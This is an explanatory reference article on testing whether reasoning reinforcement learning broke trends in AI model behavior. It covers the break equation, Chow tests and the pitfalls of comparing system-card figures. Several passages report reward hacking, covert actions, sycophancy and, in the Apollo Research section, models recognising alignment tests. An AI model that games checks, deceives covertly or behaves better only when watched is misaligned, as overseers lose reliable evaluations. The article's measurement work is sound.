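# Reasoning reinforcement learning as a structural break in trends of AI model behavior

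## What reasoning reinforcement learning changed, and what a structural break is

Reasoning reinforcement learning (reasoning RL) is a way of training large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Before answering, the model writes a long chain of thought, which is step-by-step working in ordinary text. It earns a reward when the result is correct, which a program can usually check. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released a preview of its first such model in September 2024, and most of its large competitors had released their own by the next spring.

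Developers and outside researchers measure what models can do and also how they behave, such as how often a model makes up an answer or complies with a harmful request. A behavior series is one such measurement recorded for successive models in order of release. Suppose someone has a series of eight points and expects the behavior to keep improving (or worsening) with each release, as it did over the first four. Those four points all come from models that predate reasoning RL. A company planning its safeguards, or a regulator deciding whether a problem needs a rule, would like to use that trend to predict the next few releases. They can do so only if the older half of the data is still evidence about new models. If it isn't, statisticians say the series has a structural break.

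### Training before reasoning RL

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, the developer uses a very large body of text to adjust the model's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to each next token (a word or a piece of one), given the tokens before. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, note that this objective stayed the same while models grew from the 1.5 billion parameters of GPT-2 to several hundred billion. The objective favors likely text, which can be false.

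Post-training is what the developer does to the model after pretraining. It commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning, which is more next-token prediction, but on examples of the answers the developer wants. Reinforcement learning comes next. In reinforcement learning generally, a system tries something and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm shifts the system toward actions that receive higher rewards.

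For several years, the standard form of reinforcement learning for language models was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the better of two responses, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model that training started from keeps the language model from producing gibberish that scores well.

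The reward in RLHF is an estimate of human approval. People approve of true answers, but they also like agreeable ones, and they miss errors they can't check for. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024) describes overly agreeable or inaccurate responses as a possible result of training for user satisfaction.

### Reasoning RL, step by step

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published a detailed account of the newer method in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). The company first trained an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model with no supervised fine-tuning in between.

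For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts of up to 32,768 tokens each (the developers later doubled the limit), with a chain of thought followed by a final answer. A program then graded the attempts. For math problems, it compared the final answer, which had to appear in a fixed place such as a box, with the known solution. For programming problems, it ran the code against prepared test cases. Attempts also earned an equally weighted second reward for putting their reasoning between the required tags, but neither reward depended on what the reasoning contained.

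The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then compared the 16 attempts with one another. Each attempt *i* with reward *r* got an advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, ignoring the format reward. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the four correct attempts more probable and the other twelve less probable, within limits on how far one step can move the model. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. DeepSeek used 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps.

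On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew steadily longer, although it was not rewarded for length. It checked earlier steps and tried alternative approaches more often, although DeepSeek's developers had not shown it examples of either.

Rule-based rewards differ from human approval largely in what earns the reward. A rater, or a reward model that imitates raters, judges the whole response, while the rule checks only the final answer. A rambling response that ends with the right number therefore gets full marks for accuracy, and a careful, well-hedged one that ends with the wrong number gets none. DeepSeek chose rules for reasoning tasks partly because, in its experience, learned reward models are open to reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring)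 when training runs at large scale. Persuasive writing is less likely to affect the result of a set of test cases than a rater's judgment. But the tests are still only a proxy for the task, and code that passes them for a bad reason gets the same reward as code that works.

Hallucination and reward hacking are the two usual examples of behaviors that might have broken trend. Hallucination, or stating falsehoods as fact, is an example because training that rewards only correct answers will sometimes reward a guess but never "I don't know." Reward hacking is an example because reasoning RL pushes a model hard toward passing automatic checks, and a model can pass a check without doing the task.

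Released reasoning models have usually been through more than this one procedure. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was hard to read, so the developers trained the released DeepSeek-R1 on thousands of examples of readable reasoning before applying reinforcement learning. They then did another round of supervised fine-tuning, which included material such as writing tasks, and a second round of reinforcement learning, which combined the rules with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper reports using the preference rewards only in the final 400 of that round's 1,700 steps, because longer exposure to them could bring back reward hacking. Human approval was therefore still part of the training, and a change in behavior between an older model and DeepSeek-R1 could come from any of these stages.

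### The first reasoning models

OpenAI announced o1-preview on September 12, 2024, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), and said that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. The full o1 followed on December 5, 2024. DeepSeek-R1, whose training is described above, came out in January 2025.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24, 2025. That day, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) described it in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* as the company's first reasoning model. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Claude 3.7 Sonnet hybrid AI model* explains that it could answer directly or use an "extended thinking" mode first, so testers can compare its behavior with and without reasoning. OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini on April 16, 2025. OpenAI's (2025) *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reports that the models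 were again trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, and that they could now search the web and run Python code while reasoning.

The candidate break date is September 2024 for OpenAI's models and February 2025 for Anthropic's, so no single date fits the whole industry. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared, Willison counted Mistral and Meta's Llama as the only big model families still without an official reasoning model. In a series that pools several developers, a model released in early 2025 could belong on either side of the break, so each model has to be labeled by its training rather than its release date.

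### The equation of a break

A structural break is a change in the parameters of the process behind a series, so that one fitted line no longer describes both sides. For a series with a straight trend, the whole idea fits in one equation:

*y* = *a* + *bt* + (*c* + *dt*)*D*

Here *y* is the measured behavior, *t* counts releases, and *D* is 0 for models before the break and 1 for models after it. Before the break, the equation is the line *a* + *bt*, with level *a* and slope *b*. After it, *c* changes the level and *d* changes the slope. If *c* and *d* are both zero, there is no break in the trend. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, calls a break full when all the coefficients change and partial when only some do. He also allows for a break in variance, in which the line stays the same but the scatter around it widens or narrows. This doesn't change the central forecast, but it does change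 how much confidence the forecast deserves.

The value of *c* depends on where the count of releases starts. *The performance of interrupted time series designs* (van Leeuwen, Lugtig and Feskens, 2024) uses the same equation and advises centering time on the event, so that *t* = 0 at the break and *c* is the jump itself. Otherwise *c* can be badly misleading. For example, if a series has no jump but its slope changes from −2 to +2 at the fifth release, numbering the releases 1 to 8 gives *c* = −20, which looks like a large sudden drop. The version of the equation in *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* multiplies *d* by the time elapsed since the break, which removes the problem wherever the count starts.

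Van Leeuwen and colleagues fitted the equation to the math scores of Dutch primary-school pupils around the first COVID-19 lockdown. In one cohort, scores had been rising by 29.46 points per unit of time. At the lockdown they dropped by 5.22 points, and the slope afterwards was lower by 7.34, so both *c* and *d* were negative. But when the researchers added a squared term, to allow for children learning more slowly as they get older, the estimated change in slope became +24.78. The researchers thought this was likely because the cohort had only three time points after the lockdown began, and behavior series are often about that short.

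### Three forms, and what one line does to each

In their guide to evaluating health policies, *Interrupted time series analysis using autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models*, Schaffer, Dobbins and Pearson (2021) distinguish three kinds of change. A level shift is a lasting jump (*c* is nonzero and *d* is zero). A slope change, which they call a ramp, is a lasting change in rate (*d* is nonzero). A pulse is a temporary deviation, and modeling it requires adding a term to the equation above that equals 1 at the affected release and 0 everywhere else.

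The table illustrates all three patterns with invented numbers. An unwanted behavior has a rate of 48% at *t* = −4 and falls by 2 percentage points per release, so the old line reaches 40% at *t* = 0, the first reasoning model. For each pattern, the table compares forecasts from one ordinary least-squares line through all eight points with the rates that would occur if the pattern continued.

| Form | Rates before (*t* = −4 to −1) | Rates after (*t* = 0 to 3) | Slope of one line | *t* = 4: forecast / actual | *t* = 7: forecast / actual |
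|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level shift (*c* = 12) | 48, 46, 44, 42 | 52, 50, 48, 46 | +0.3 | 48.3 / 44 | 49.1 / 38 |
| Slope change (*d* = 4) | 48, 46, 44, 42 | 40, 42, 44, 46 | −0.4 | 42.3 / 48 | 41.1 / 54 |
| Pulse (+12 at *t* = 0 only) | 48, 46, 44, 42 | 52, 38, 36, 34 | −1.9 | 34.1 / 32 | 28.6 / 26 |

With the level shift, the rate falls at every release except one, but the single line slopes slightly upward. Someone relying on that line would report that the behavior is slowly getting worse, and their forecast for *t* = 7 would be 11 points too high. With the slope change, the rate has been climbing since the first reasoning model, but the earlier points pull the line down, so the forecast for *t* = 7 is 13 points too low. Underestimating the rate is the more dangerous mistake for a safety-relevant behavior. In both cases the error grows with each further release.

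The pulse does little harm to the single line, whose forecast is off by less than 3 percentage points. The risk here is overcorrecting. A forecaster who is sure that reasoning RL changed everything might drop the first four data points and fit a new line to the last four. Because the new line starts at the temporary peak of 52%, it slopes down by 5.6 percentage points per release and gives a forecast of about 9% for *t* = 7. The actual rate is 26%, so this forecast is much less accurate than the single line's.

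The same event can also affect different series in different forms. Schaffer and colleagues cite their earlier study of bad publicity about statins, which are cholesterol-lowering drugs. The number of patients stopping treatment rose only for a while (a pulse), whereas dispensing fell and stayed down (a level shift). There is no particular reason to expect the effects on hallucination and reward hacking to share a form either.

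The forms are hardest to tell apart when people most want a forecast. At *t* = 0 in the invented data, the level shift and the pulse are both at 52%, but at the next release the level shift is at 50% and the pulse is at 38%. The slope change is at 40%, exactly on the old trend, so it isn't visible yet. Schaffer and colleagues recommend choosing the expected shape in advance, based on what is known about the event and the outcome, and a forecaster with data from only one reasoning model has little else to go on.

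## Building a series whose points can be compared

Anyone who fits the break equation from the previous section must first decide what *y* measures, which models supply the points, what *t* counts, and which models get *D* = 1. A bad decision can create a false break in behavior or hide a real one. They must also check the published numbers, because developers sometimes change a model or a test and keep the old name.

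### The behavior and its metric

The word "hallucination" can refer to several metrics. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model inside GPT-5, with its predecessor o3. On prompts resembling real ChatGPT use, with web browsing on, gpt-5-thinking's share of factual claims containing an error was 65% smaller, and its share of responses with at least one major error was 78% smaller. On SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, the hallucination rate without web access fell by only 13%, from 0.46 to 0.40. All three measures are reasonable, but a chart that switched from one to another partway would be meaningless.

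When a trend has to cross September 2024, the choice of metric usually depends on which models have results. OpenAI has published SimpleQA results for GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5, so that series has points on both sides of the date. A metric invented in 2025 can't show a break unless someone also runs it on older models.

The denominator also needs checking. OpenAI describes SimpleQA as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but its December 2024 system card for o1 gives an accuracy of 0.47 and a hallucination rate of 0.44. These add up to 0.91, whereas shares of attempted answers would add up to 1. The rates therefore seem to be shares of all questions, with o1 not answering the other 9%. Dividing by attempted answers would raise o1's hallucination rate to 0.48, so a series that mixed the two definitions could show a jump of 4 percentage points even if behavior hadn't changed.

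### One developer or all, every release or only the best

It's safest to start with models from one developer, because developers choose their own tests and settings. A series that combines developers only works if one tester has run the same test on all the models. Small models also need their own series, because results will rise and fall with model size if a series alternates between sizes. In April 2025, OpenAI reported a SimpleQA hallucination rate of 0.79 for o4-mini and 0.51 for o3, and noted that smaller models have less world knowledge and tend to hallucinate more.

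Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, prepared its data in four ways for *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). The first used only models that beat every earlier release. The second used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other two converted the record-setting models into daily values. Epoch's broad conclusions about capabilities held in all four.

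A series that tracks an unwanted behavior should include every main release, because a series of record lows can never rise. As first published, the SimpleQA hallucination rates of OpenAI's larger models are 0.61 (GPT-4o), 0.44 (o1-preview), 0.44 (o1), 0.51 (o3) and 0.40 (gpt-5-thinking). The record-only method, which keeps only new lows, would leave GPT-4o, o1-preview and gpt-5-thinking. It would drop o3, the result that made people ask whether the trend had changed.

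### The horizontal axis

Measuring time in releases is simple, but it makes the slope depend on the release schedule. If a behavior improves by 6 points a year, that is 3 points per release for a developer with two releases a year and 1.5 for one with four. Calendar dates avoid this, and they suit a forecaster who wants to predict how next year's models will behave.

Plotting behavior against a capability score instead of release date lets researchers ask whether reasoning models behave differently from equally capable models without that training. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one capability score. In data from September 2026, Epoch AI gives a score of 137.6 to GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model that OpenAI released in February 2025, and 142.7 to o1, an older reasoning model. GPT-4.5 therefore comes after o1 on a date axis but before it on a capability axis.

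Whether a break appears at all can depend on which of the two axes is used. Epoch AI's fitted line for reasoning models starts almost 5 points above its non-reasoning line in September 2024 and climbs by 14 points a year, compared with 6. (The date of the speedup is disputed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts it in April 2024, before any reasoning model was out.) A behavior that depended on capability alone would therefore break trend when plotted against dates, but not when plotted against the ECI. But reasoning RL itself raises capability, and plotting against the ECI hides any effect it has on behavior by doing so, so the lack of a break on that axis doesn't mean that the training made no difference.

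The ideal axis might be the amount of reasoning RL. DeepSeek published its number of training steps, but OpenAI's system cards for o1, o3-mini and o3 only mention "large-scale" reinforcement learning, and this axis can't be used for most commercial models.

### Which models count as reasoning models

Because *D* depends only on a model's training, the series must also record whether the model reasoned during the test. Labeling is easy for GPT-4o and o1, but harder for several later kinds of model.

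**Hybrid models.** Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the same parameters whether extended thinking is on or off, so both settings get *D* = 1. They belong on two separate lines, because a series that used thinking-off results one year and thinking-on results the next would mix a change of model with a change of setting. It's tempting to treat the thinking-off setting as the continuation of the older series, since it writes answers the way older models did. But reasoning RL has already changed the parameters, so it is no substitute for an untrained model. (Comparing the two settings does provide some causal evidence, which a later section covers.)

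Many reasoning models have an effort setting that lets the user choose how much the model reasons. The series should use one setting, preferably the default, and the tester should also run the lowest and highest settings on at least one model. If the results at those two settings differ by more than the results between releases, the choice of setting could determine the trend. A setting that wasn't tested separately shouldn't get its own point. For example, OpenAI did not repeat its safety tests on gpt-5-thinking-pro, which is gpt-5-thinking with extra parallel computation, because it considered the gpt-5-thinking results strong proxies. Entering those results again for gpt-5-thinking-pro would count the same data twice.

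**Routed systems.** At launch, GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a system of several models. A router sent each conversation to either the fast gpt-5-main or gpt-5-thinking, and smaller versions took over once users reached their limits. The SimpleQA hallucination rates were 0.47 for gpt-5-main and 0.40 for gpt-5-thinking, so the system's rate depended on the router. OpenAI kept retraining the router, so the rate could drift even if neither model changed. Entering the components separately solves this. OpenAI treats gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3. It lists only the thinking models as trained to reason through reinforcement learning, so gpt-5-main gets *D* = 0, at least provisionally.

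**"Non-reasoning" models with more RL.** Epoch AI concedes that its split between reasoning and non-reasoning models isn't clean, because heavier RL in post-training, more computation at the time of answering, and visible reasoning all arrived within the same few months. A model could have had heavier RL without visible reasoning. Models can also pick up habits from other models through training data. In its *GPT-4.5 System Card*, OpenAI (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning and RLHF similar to GPT-4o's, which makes GPT-4.5 a non-reasoning model, but also mentions techniques that use data derived from smaller models, without identifying those models.

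In its September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI classified models mostly by release date. It counted every model up to and including GPT-4.5 as non-reasoning, apart from seven named exceptions, and every later model as reasoning. This shortcut does little harm in a fit that uses only record-setting models, but it would mislabel some models in a series of all releases. For example, GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025 without o1-style reasoning training, and Alibaba released separate "Instruct" and "Thinking" versions of the same Qwen3 model on the same day in July 2025. The rule would count all three as reasoning models.

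A better rule labels each model as reasoning, non-reasoning or unclear. An analyst can then fit the series three times, counting the unclear models as reasoning, then as non-reasoning, then leaving them out. If the estimated break appears in all three fits, it doesn't depend on how the unclear models are labeled. Otherwise, the analyst should report a range of estimates.

### The same name with different values

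OpenAI reports results for older models next to each new one, which looks like a ready-made series. However, several values changed between cards.

| Test (hallucination rate) | Model | First value | Later value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | 0.61 (Dec 2024) | 0.52 (Aug 2025) | −0.09 |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 0.44 (Dec 2024) | 0.44 (Apr 2025) | 0 |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 0.51 (Apr 2025) | 0.46 (Aug 2025) | −0.05 |
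| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 0.79 (Apr 2025) | 0.75 (Aug 2025) | −0.04 |
| PersonQA | o1 | 0.20 (Dec 2024) | 0.16 (Apr 2025) | −0.04 |

The larger SimpleQA changes are too big to be due to chance. With 4,000 questions and a rate near 0.5, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 4,000), or about 0.008. Two independent measurements of an unchanged model should therefore differ by less than about 0.022 in 95% of cases.

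OpenAI warns in several cards that comparison values for live models come from their latest versions and may differ from the values at launch. A model may therefore have changed while keeping its name. The test settings may also have changed, and readers can't tell from the cards how much of a difference in values comes from each.

Updates alone can change these numbers. In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports a SimpleQA hallucination rate of 0.49 for the August version and 0.52 for the October version. GPT-4o changed more on some safety tests. In one, a user tries to trick the model into revealing a math answer that its instructions tell it to withhold. GPT-4o passed 33% of the time in the December 2024 card and 62% in the *o3-mini System Card* less than two months later. OpenAI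 (2025) explains in the later card that it had trained GPT-4o to follow such instructions in the meantime.

These gaps matter for the step from o1 to o3, where SimpleQA hallucination rose by 0.07, from 0.44 to 0.51. GPT-4o's value changed by more than that under the same name. If o3's August value replaces its April one, the rise shrinks to 0.02, which is small enough to be due to chance. That comparison isn't quite fair, because OpenAI didn't publish a new value for o1 in August, and o1's might have fallen too. Still, SimpleQA is weak evidence of a rise.

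Comparing models within one card is normally the safest option, and the 0.07 comes from one card. But in that card, o1's two SimpleQA figures (accuracy and hallucination) are identical to those in the December card, while both its PersonQA figures differ. OpenAI may have reused the SimpleQA values without rerunning the test.

PersonQA, OpenAI's test of facts about people, gives a clearer result. The April card reports false-answer rates of 0.16 for o1 and 0.33 for o3, a rise of 0.17. Using o1's December value of 0.20 still leaves a rise of 0.13, so re-measurement changes the size of the rise but doesn't eliminate it. Between the two measurements, o1's correct answers fell from 0.55 to 0.47 and its false ones from 0.20 to 0.16, so its attempt rate dropped from 75% to 63%, because of either the newer version or the newer test setup.

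Values published later are not always newer measurements, either. In the GPT-4.5 card of February 2025, GPT-4o's scores on the math-tutor test (33%) and two other instruction tests return to their December values. It is much more likely that these were copied than that all three tests were rerun with identical results. The same card lists a PersonQA accuracy of 0.28 and a hallucination rate of 0.52 for GPT-4o. The two preceding cards list those figures for the smaller GPT-4o mini, so the column is probably mislabeled. In a series, the hallucination rate would fall by 0.33 from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 if the card's figure for GPT-4o is correct, but by only 0.11 if the December figure of 0.30 is correct.

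Changes to the comparison model can also make the effect of reasoning RL look smaller. On OpenAI's harder refusal test, o1 scored 0.92 in both December and February, while GPT-4o rose from 0.71 to 0.83, so the gap between them shrank from 0.21 to 0.09. To measure what reasoning RL did, it is better to use the version of each model that was current at its release. Developers often offer these versions to programmers under names that include a date.

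### Token limits, tools, graders and tests

Some test conditions, such as token limits, are especially dangerous because they tend to change at the same point in the series as the training. Older models wrote short answers, so a limit of a few thousand tokens never affected them. A reasoning model may use up the same limit before it answers, and the grader then records a failure or an abstention. Raising the limit only for reasoning models is better than cutting them off, but it is cleanest to set one limit that hardly any run of any model reaches, and to report the share of runs that reach it.

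The surrounding software can differ in the same way. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, runs models inside an agent scaffold, a program that carries out a model's commands and returns the results. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR used one scaffold for most models but slightly modified it for o1 and o1-preview. That was sensible if the aim was to get the best performance from each model. But in a trend, the modification coincides with the first reasoning models, so fitting the data cannot separate the effects of the two.

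A model that can search the web needs to guess less often, so a hallucination series that spans the break should use results with tools off throughout. OpenAI reports results for GPT-5 and o3 both with and without browsing, and the results with browsing allow a second, shorter series for models as people actually use them.

The grader is often a language model that makes its own errors. When OpenAI compared its grader with people on ChatGPT-style prompts, the two agreed on whether a claim was true 75% of the time. After looking at the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to be better than the people at finding errors. Changing what the grader counts can affect results far more than any difference between models. After its first report on GPT-5, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, adopted a stricter definition of deception in one coding environment. In *Apollo's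 GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, the rate for that environment falls from 57% to 2.1%. A tester who keeps every model's full responses can easily correct for such a change by running the new grader on all the old responses, including those from models that are no longer available.

Tests also stop showing improvement once models score close to the maximum. In December 2024, GPT-4o scored 0.99 and o1 scored 1 on OpenAI's standard test for disallowed content. In August 2025, OpenAI said that the test no longer gave a useful signal and that it would soon stop publishing the results, in favor of a harder test. By the time of GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI was also estimating how common violations would be across representative conversations.

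Joining these results into one series would be seriously misleading because they measure different things. For harassment, o3 scores 0.99 on the old test, the August version of GPT-5's default model scores 0.65 on the harder one, and the estimate for GPT-5.4 Thinking is 99.95%. On a chart, this would look like a sharp drop followed by a full recovery, which is the pulse described in the previous section. OpenAI also says that error rates on the harder test don't represent ordinary traffic.

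A final problem is a test built from one model's failures. OpenAI ran GPT-4.5 and several other models on adversarial prompts that testers had written against o3-mini. o3-mini responded safely to 26% of these prompts and GPT-4o to 50%. On a second set, which OpenAI had created for a different system, o3-mini scored 61% and GPT-4o 40%, so the two sets rank the models' safety in opposite orders. Measuring a trend across the break requires questions that nobody selected for being hard for the models on one side of it.

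### Models that recognize a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. Apollo Research found that in 48% of samples, GPT-5 reasoned about how its environment would be graded or what the environment would reward. In 14%, it recognized that it was being tested for alignment, which includes honesty and ethical conduct. If models on one side of the break recognize tests more often and behave better when they do, the series will show an improvement that users don't see.

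The evidence that GPT-5 behaves better for this reason is weak. OpenAI's system card reported that samples in which GPT-5 showed awareness contained fewer covert actions (secretly breaking rules or deceiving people). When Apollo Research reran the analysis with better graders, differences between environments explained the pattern. Within individual environments there was generally no significant relationship, and in the one exception awareness was associated with more covert actions. Apollo Research no longer treats the correlation as clear evidence, but says it can't rule the problem out.

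Its figures allow a rough estimate of how much awareness of being tested could have lowered the measured rate. GPT-5's overall rate of covert actions was 2.46%. Samples that mentioned an alignment test made up 14.4% of all samples, but only 7.2% of those with covert actions. If these samples had contained covert actions as often as the rest, the overall rate would have been about 2.7%, still well below o3's 5.12%. However, the estimate only covers awareness that GPT-5 put into words, and it pools all the environments.

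Older models make the comparison even harder. They wrote no chain of thought before answering, so testers can't use the same method to count how often these models recognized a test. A rise in measured awareness after September 2024 could therefore come partly from testers being able to read the reasoning.

The best check on a test result is data from real use. OpenAI had both for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The sycophancy score on a fixed set of test conversations fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main. In early measurements on real traffic, the behavior became 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users, so the test, if anything, understated the improvement. Outside researchers rarely have access to such traffic, but they can at least use prompts that resemble it and report results separately for samples with and without signs that the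 model was aware of being tested.

### Linking an old test to a new one

When a test has to change, the remedy is to run some of the same models on both versions, which shows how much the change of test alone moves the scores. METR did this when it replaced its test suite, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the process in enough detail to work through. METR's suite measures a capability, but the procedure is the same for a behavior.

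METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The new version of the test had 228 tasks, up from 170, and METR also switched from its own testing software, Vivaria, to the widely used Inspect. To separate the effects of the two changes, METR ran o3 on both task sets with each program.

| Time horizon of o3 (minutes) | Vivaria | Inspect |
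|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 | 78 |
| New tasks | 116 | 119 |

Changing the software lowered o3's horizon by 16 minutes on the old tasks and made almost no difference on the new ones, so most of the overall increase came from the change of tasks. METR couldn't have known this if it had measured only the old tasks with the old software and the new tasks with the new software.

The next table shows seven models with both an old and a new estimate.

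| Model | Old (minutes) | New (minutes) | New ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 1.07 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 1.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 1.17 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 1.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 1.11 |

Multiplying every old value by one factor, the usual first attempt at a link, would miss that the change of test moved the GPT-4 versions and the reasoning models in opposite directions. The geometric mean of the seven ratios of new to old values is 0.96, close to no change, but it is 0.52 for the two GPT-4 versions and 1.23 for the five reasoning models. On the old tasks, o3's horizon was 11 times as long as that of the November 2023 GPT-4, and on the new ones it was 34 times as long. The change of test therefore roughly tripled the gap that someone looking for a break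 would measure. The individual estimates are uncertain (the 95% interval for that GPT-4 version runs from 1.6 to 7.5 minutes on the new tasks), but the ratio is below 1 for both GPT-4 versions and above 1 for all five reasoning models.

A link that allows the ratio to vary does better. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the seven pairs gives

new ≈ 0.35 × old^1.26

This formula can convert the horizon of a model that has only an old value. It converts Claude Sonnet 4.5's old horizon of 122 minutes to about 148, while the single factor gives 117. The formula is still rough, giving 5.1 minutes for the November 2023 GPT-4 where METR measured 3.6. It also shouldn't be used far outside the range of the overlap. For rates between 0 and 1, such as hallucination rates, the same method works on log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which keeps converted values between 0 and 1.

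A more serious weakness of this overlap is that both of its non-reasoning models have short horizons and all of its reasoning models have long ones. The seven pairs therefore can't show whether the new tasks are harder for weak models in general or suit reasoning models in particular. An overlap for a trend that crosses September 2024 should include reasoning and non-reasoning models with similar scores on the old test.

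The series should also consist of models that haven't changed. Between April and August 2025, the SimpleQA rates of o3 and o4-mini fell by 0.05 and 0.04. Lowering o1's 0.44 to about 0.40 to match would be right if OpenAI had changed the test, but not if it had updated o3 and o4-mini. Dated versions avoid this ambiguity, and models with downloadable parameters are better still because nobody can withdraw them. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because developers had retired some of them. It is therefore best to run the overlap while the old models and the old test both still work.

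For GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, METR joined the old values to the new ones. The resulting trend from 2019 had the same doubling time as before, 196 days, but for models since 2023 the doubling time shortened from 165 days to 131. Changing the test can therefore leave a long trend unchanged but alter its recent part, which forecasts depend on. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It also removed or altered some tasks because they were easy to reward-hack, so a reward-hacking series based on this suite would need its own overlap.

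The analysis code can also change over time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. The horizons in the two tables above predate this correction. A tester who has kept the raw results can easily apply such corrections to every point.

However the two segments are linked, the chart should show where the test changed. Statistical agencies routinely do this. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, marks a break in a series with the letter "b" next to the figure. METR offers both versions, each labeled, on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A chart of model behavior can leave a gap between the two segments and plot the models that took both versions of the test in each segment.

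In the equation, the change of test gets a term of its own:

*y* = *a* + *bt* + (*c* + *dt*)*D* + *eS*

*S* is 0 for results from the old test and 1 for results from the new one, and *e* is the jump caused by changing tests. (If the effect differs between models, as it did for METR, one constant *e* is not enough.) If every non-reasoning model has only an old result and every reasoning model only a new one, *S* equals *D* for every point, and the data determine only the sum *c* + *e*. Adding more models like these doesn't help, but running even one non-reasoning model on the new test begins to separate *c* from *e*.

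## Testing one trend against two

Two lines always fit a series at least as well as one, because they have more coefficients to adjust. In a short series, they can fit much better by chance. A test for a break compares the improvement in fit with the improvement expected by chance.

### The Chow test

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test in 1960. It applies when the analyst knows the break date in advance, and it tests whether *c* and *d* in the break equation are both zero. The analyst fits one line to all *n* models, measures how far each point lies from the line, and adds up the squares of those distances. This total is the residual sum of squares, RSS₁. The analyst then fits separate lines to the models before and after the break and adds their two totals to get RSS₂. The test statistic is

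*F* = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂) / 2] / [RSS₂ / (*n* − 4)]

The numerator of *F* is the squared error that the second line removes, divided by the two extra coefficients it needs. The denominator is the squared error that remains, divided by the number of models minus four, the number of coefficients in two lines. Without a break, *F* tends to be around 1 and exceeds its critical value only 5% of the time. If *F* is above that value, the analyst rejects the single line.

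For two straight lines, the 5% critical value is (ν/2) × (20^(2/ν) − 1), where ν = *n* − 4. The table gives this value for three short series. It also shows how often the test would detect the 12-point level shift from the invented example in the first section, and how often it would detect a shift half that size. These detection rates were calculated for this reference, assuming equally spaced releases, half of them on each side of the break, and random scatter around the lines with a standard deviation of 2 points.

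| Models | Critical *F* | Squared error that the second line must remove | Chance of detecting a 12-point jump | Chance of detecting a 6-point jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 19.0 | 95% | 30% | 12% |
| 8 | 6.94 | 78% | 69% | 23% |
| 10 | 5.14 | 63% | 90% | 35% |

A 12-point jump is six times the scatter, and most people would see it at once on a chart. With six models, the test still fails to detect it 70% of the time. A non-significant result from a series this short is therefore very weak evidence that the old trend continued.

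Each line also needs at least three models, because a line fits any two points perfectly. When only one or two models have come out since the break, Chow's second test is more useful. The analyst fits a line to the earlier models alone and checks whether the new ones lie further from it than forecast error would explain.

Anthropic's own results show how much one new model can change the estimated trend. The company calculates its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the combined capability score from the previous section. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that if the break is placed at Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's growth estimate rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. A reader's comment there quotes Anthropic's single-line fit through its eight frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The next model, Claude Mythos Preview, was 5.8 points above that line, but the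 one after it, Claude Opus 4.7, was only 1.0 above. Including Opus 4.7 would lower the new slope, but Anthropic's series includes only models that set a record, and Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview.

### Searching for the date

Analysts often choose a break date after seeing the data. The ordinary critical value is then too low, because trying many dates and reporting the best one makes it more likely that they find a break where there is none.

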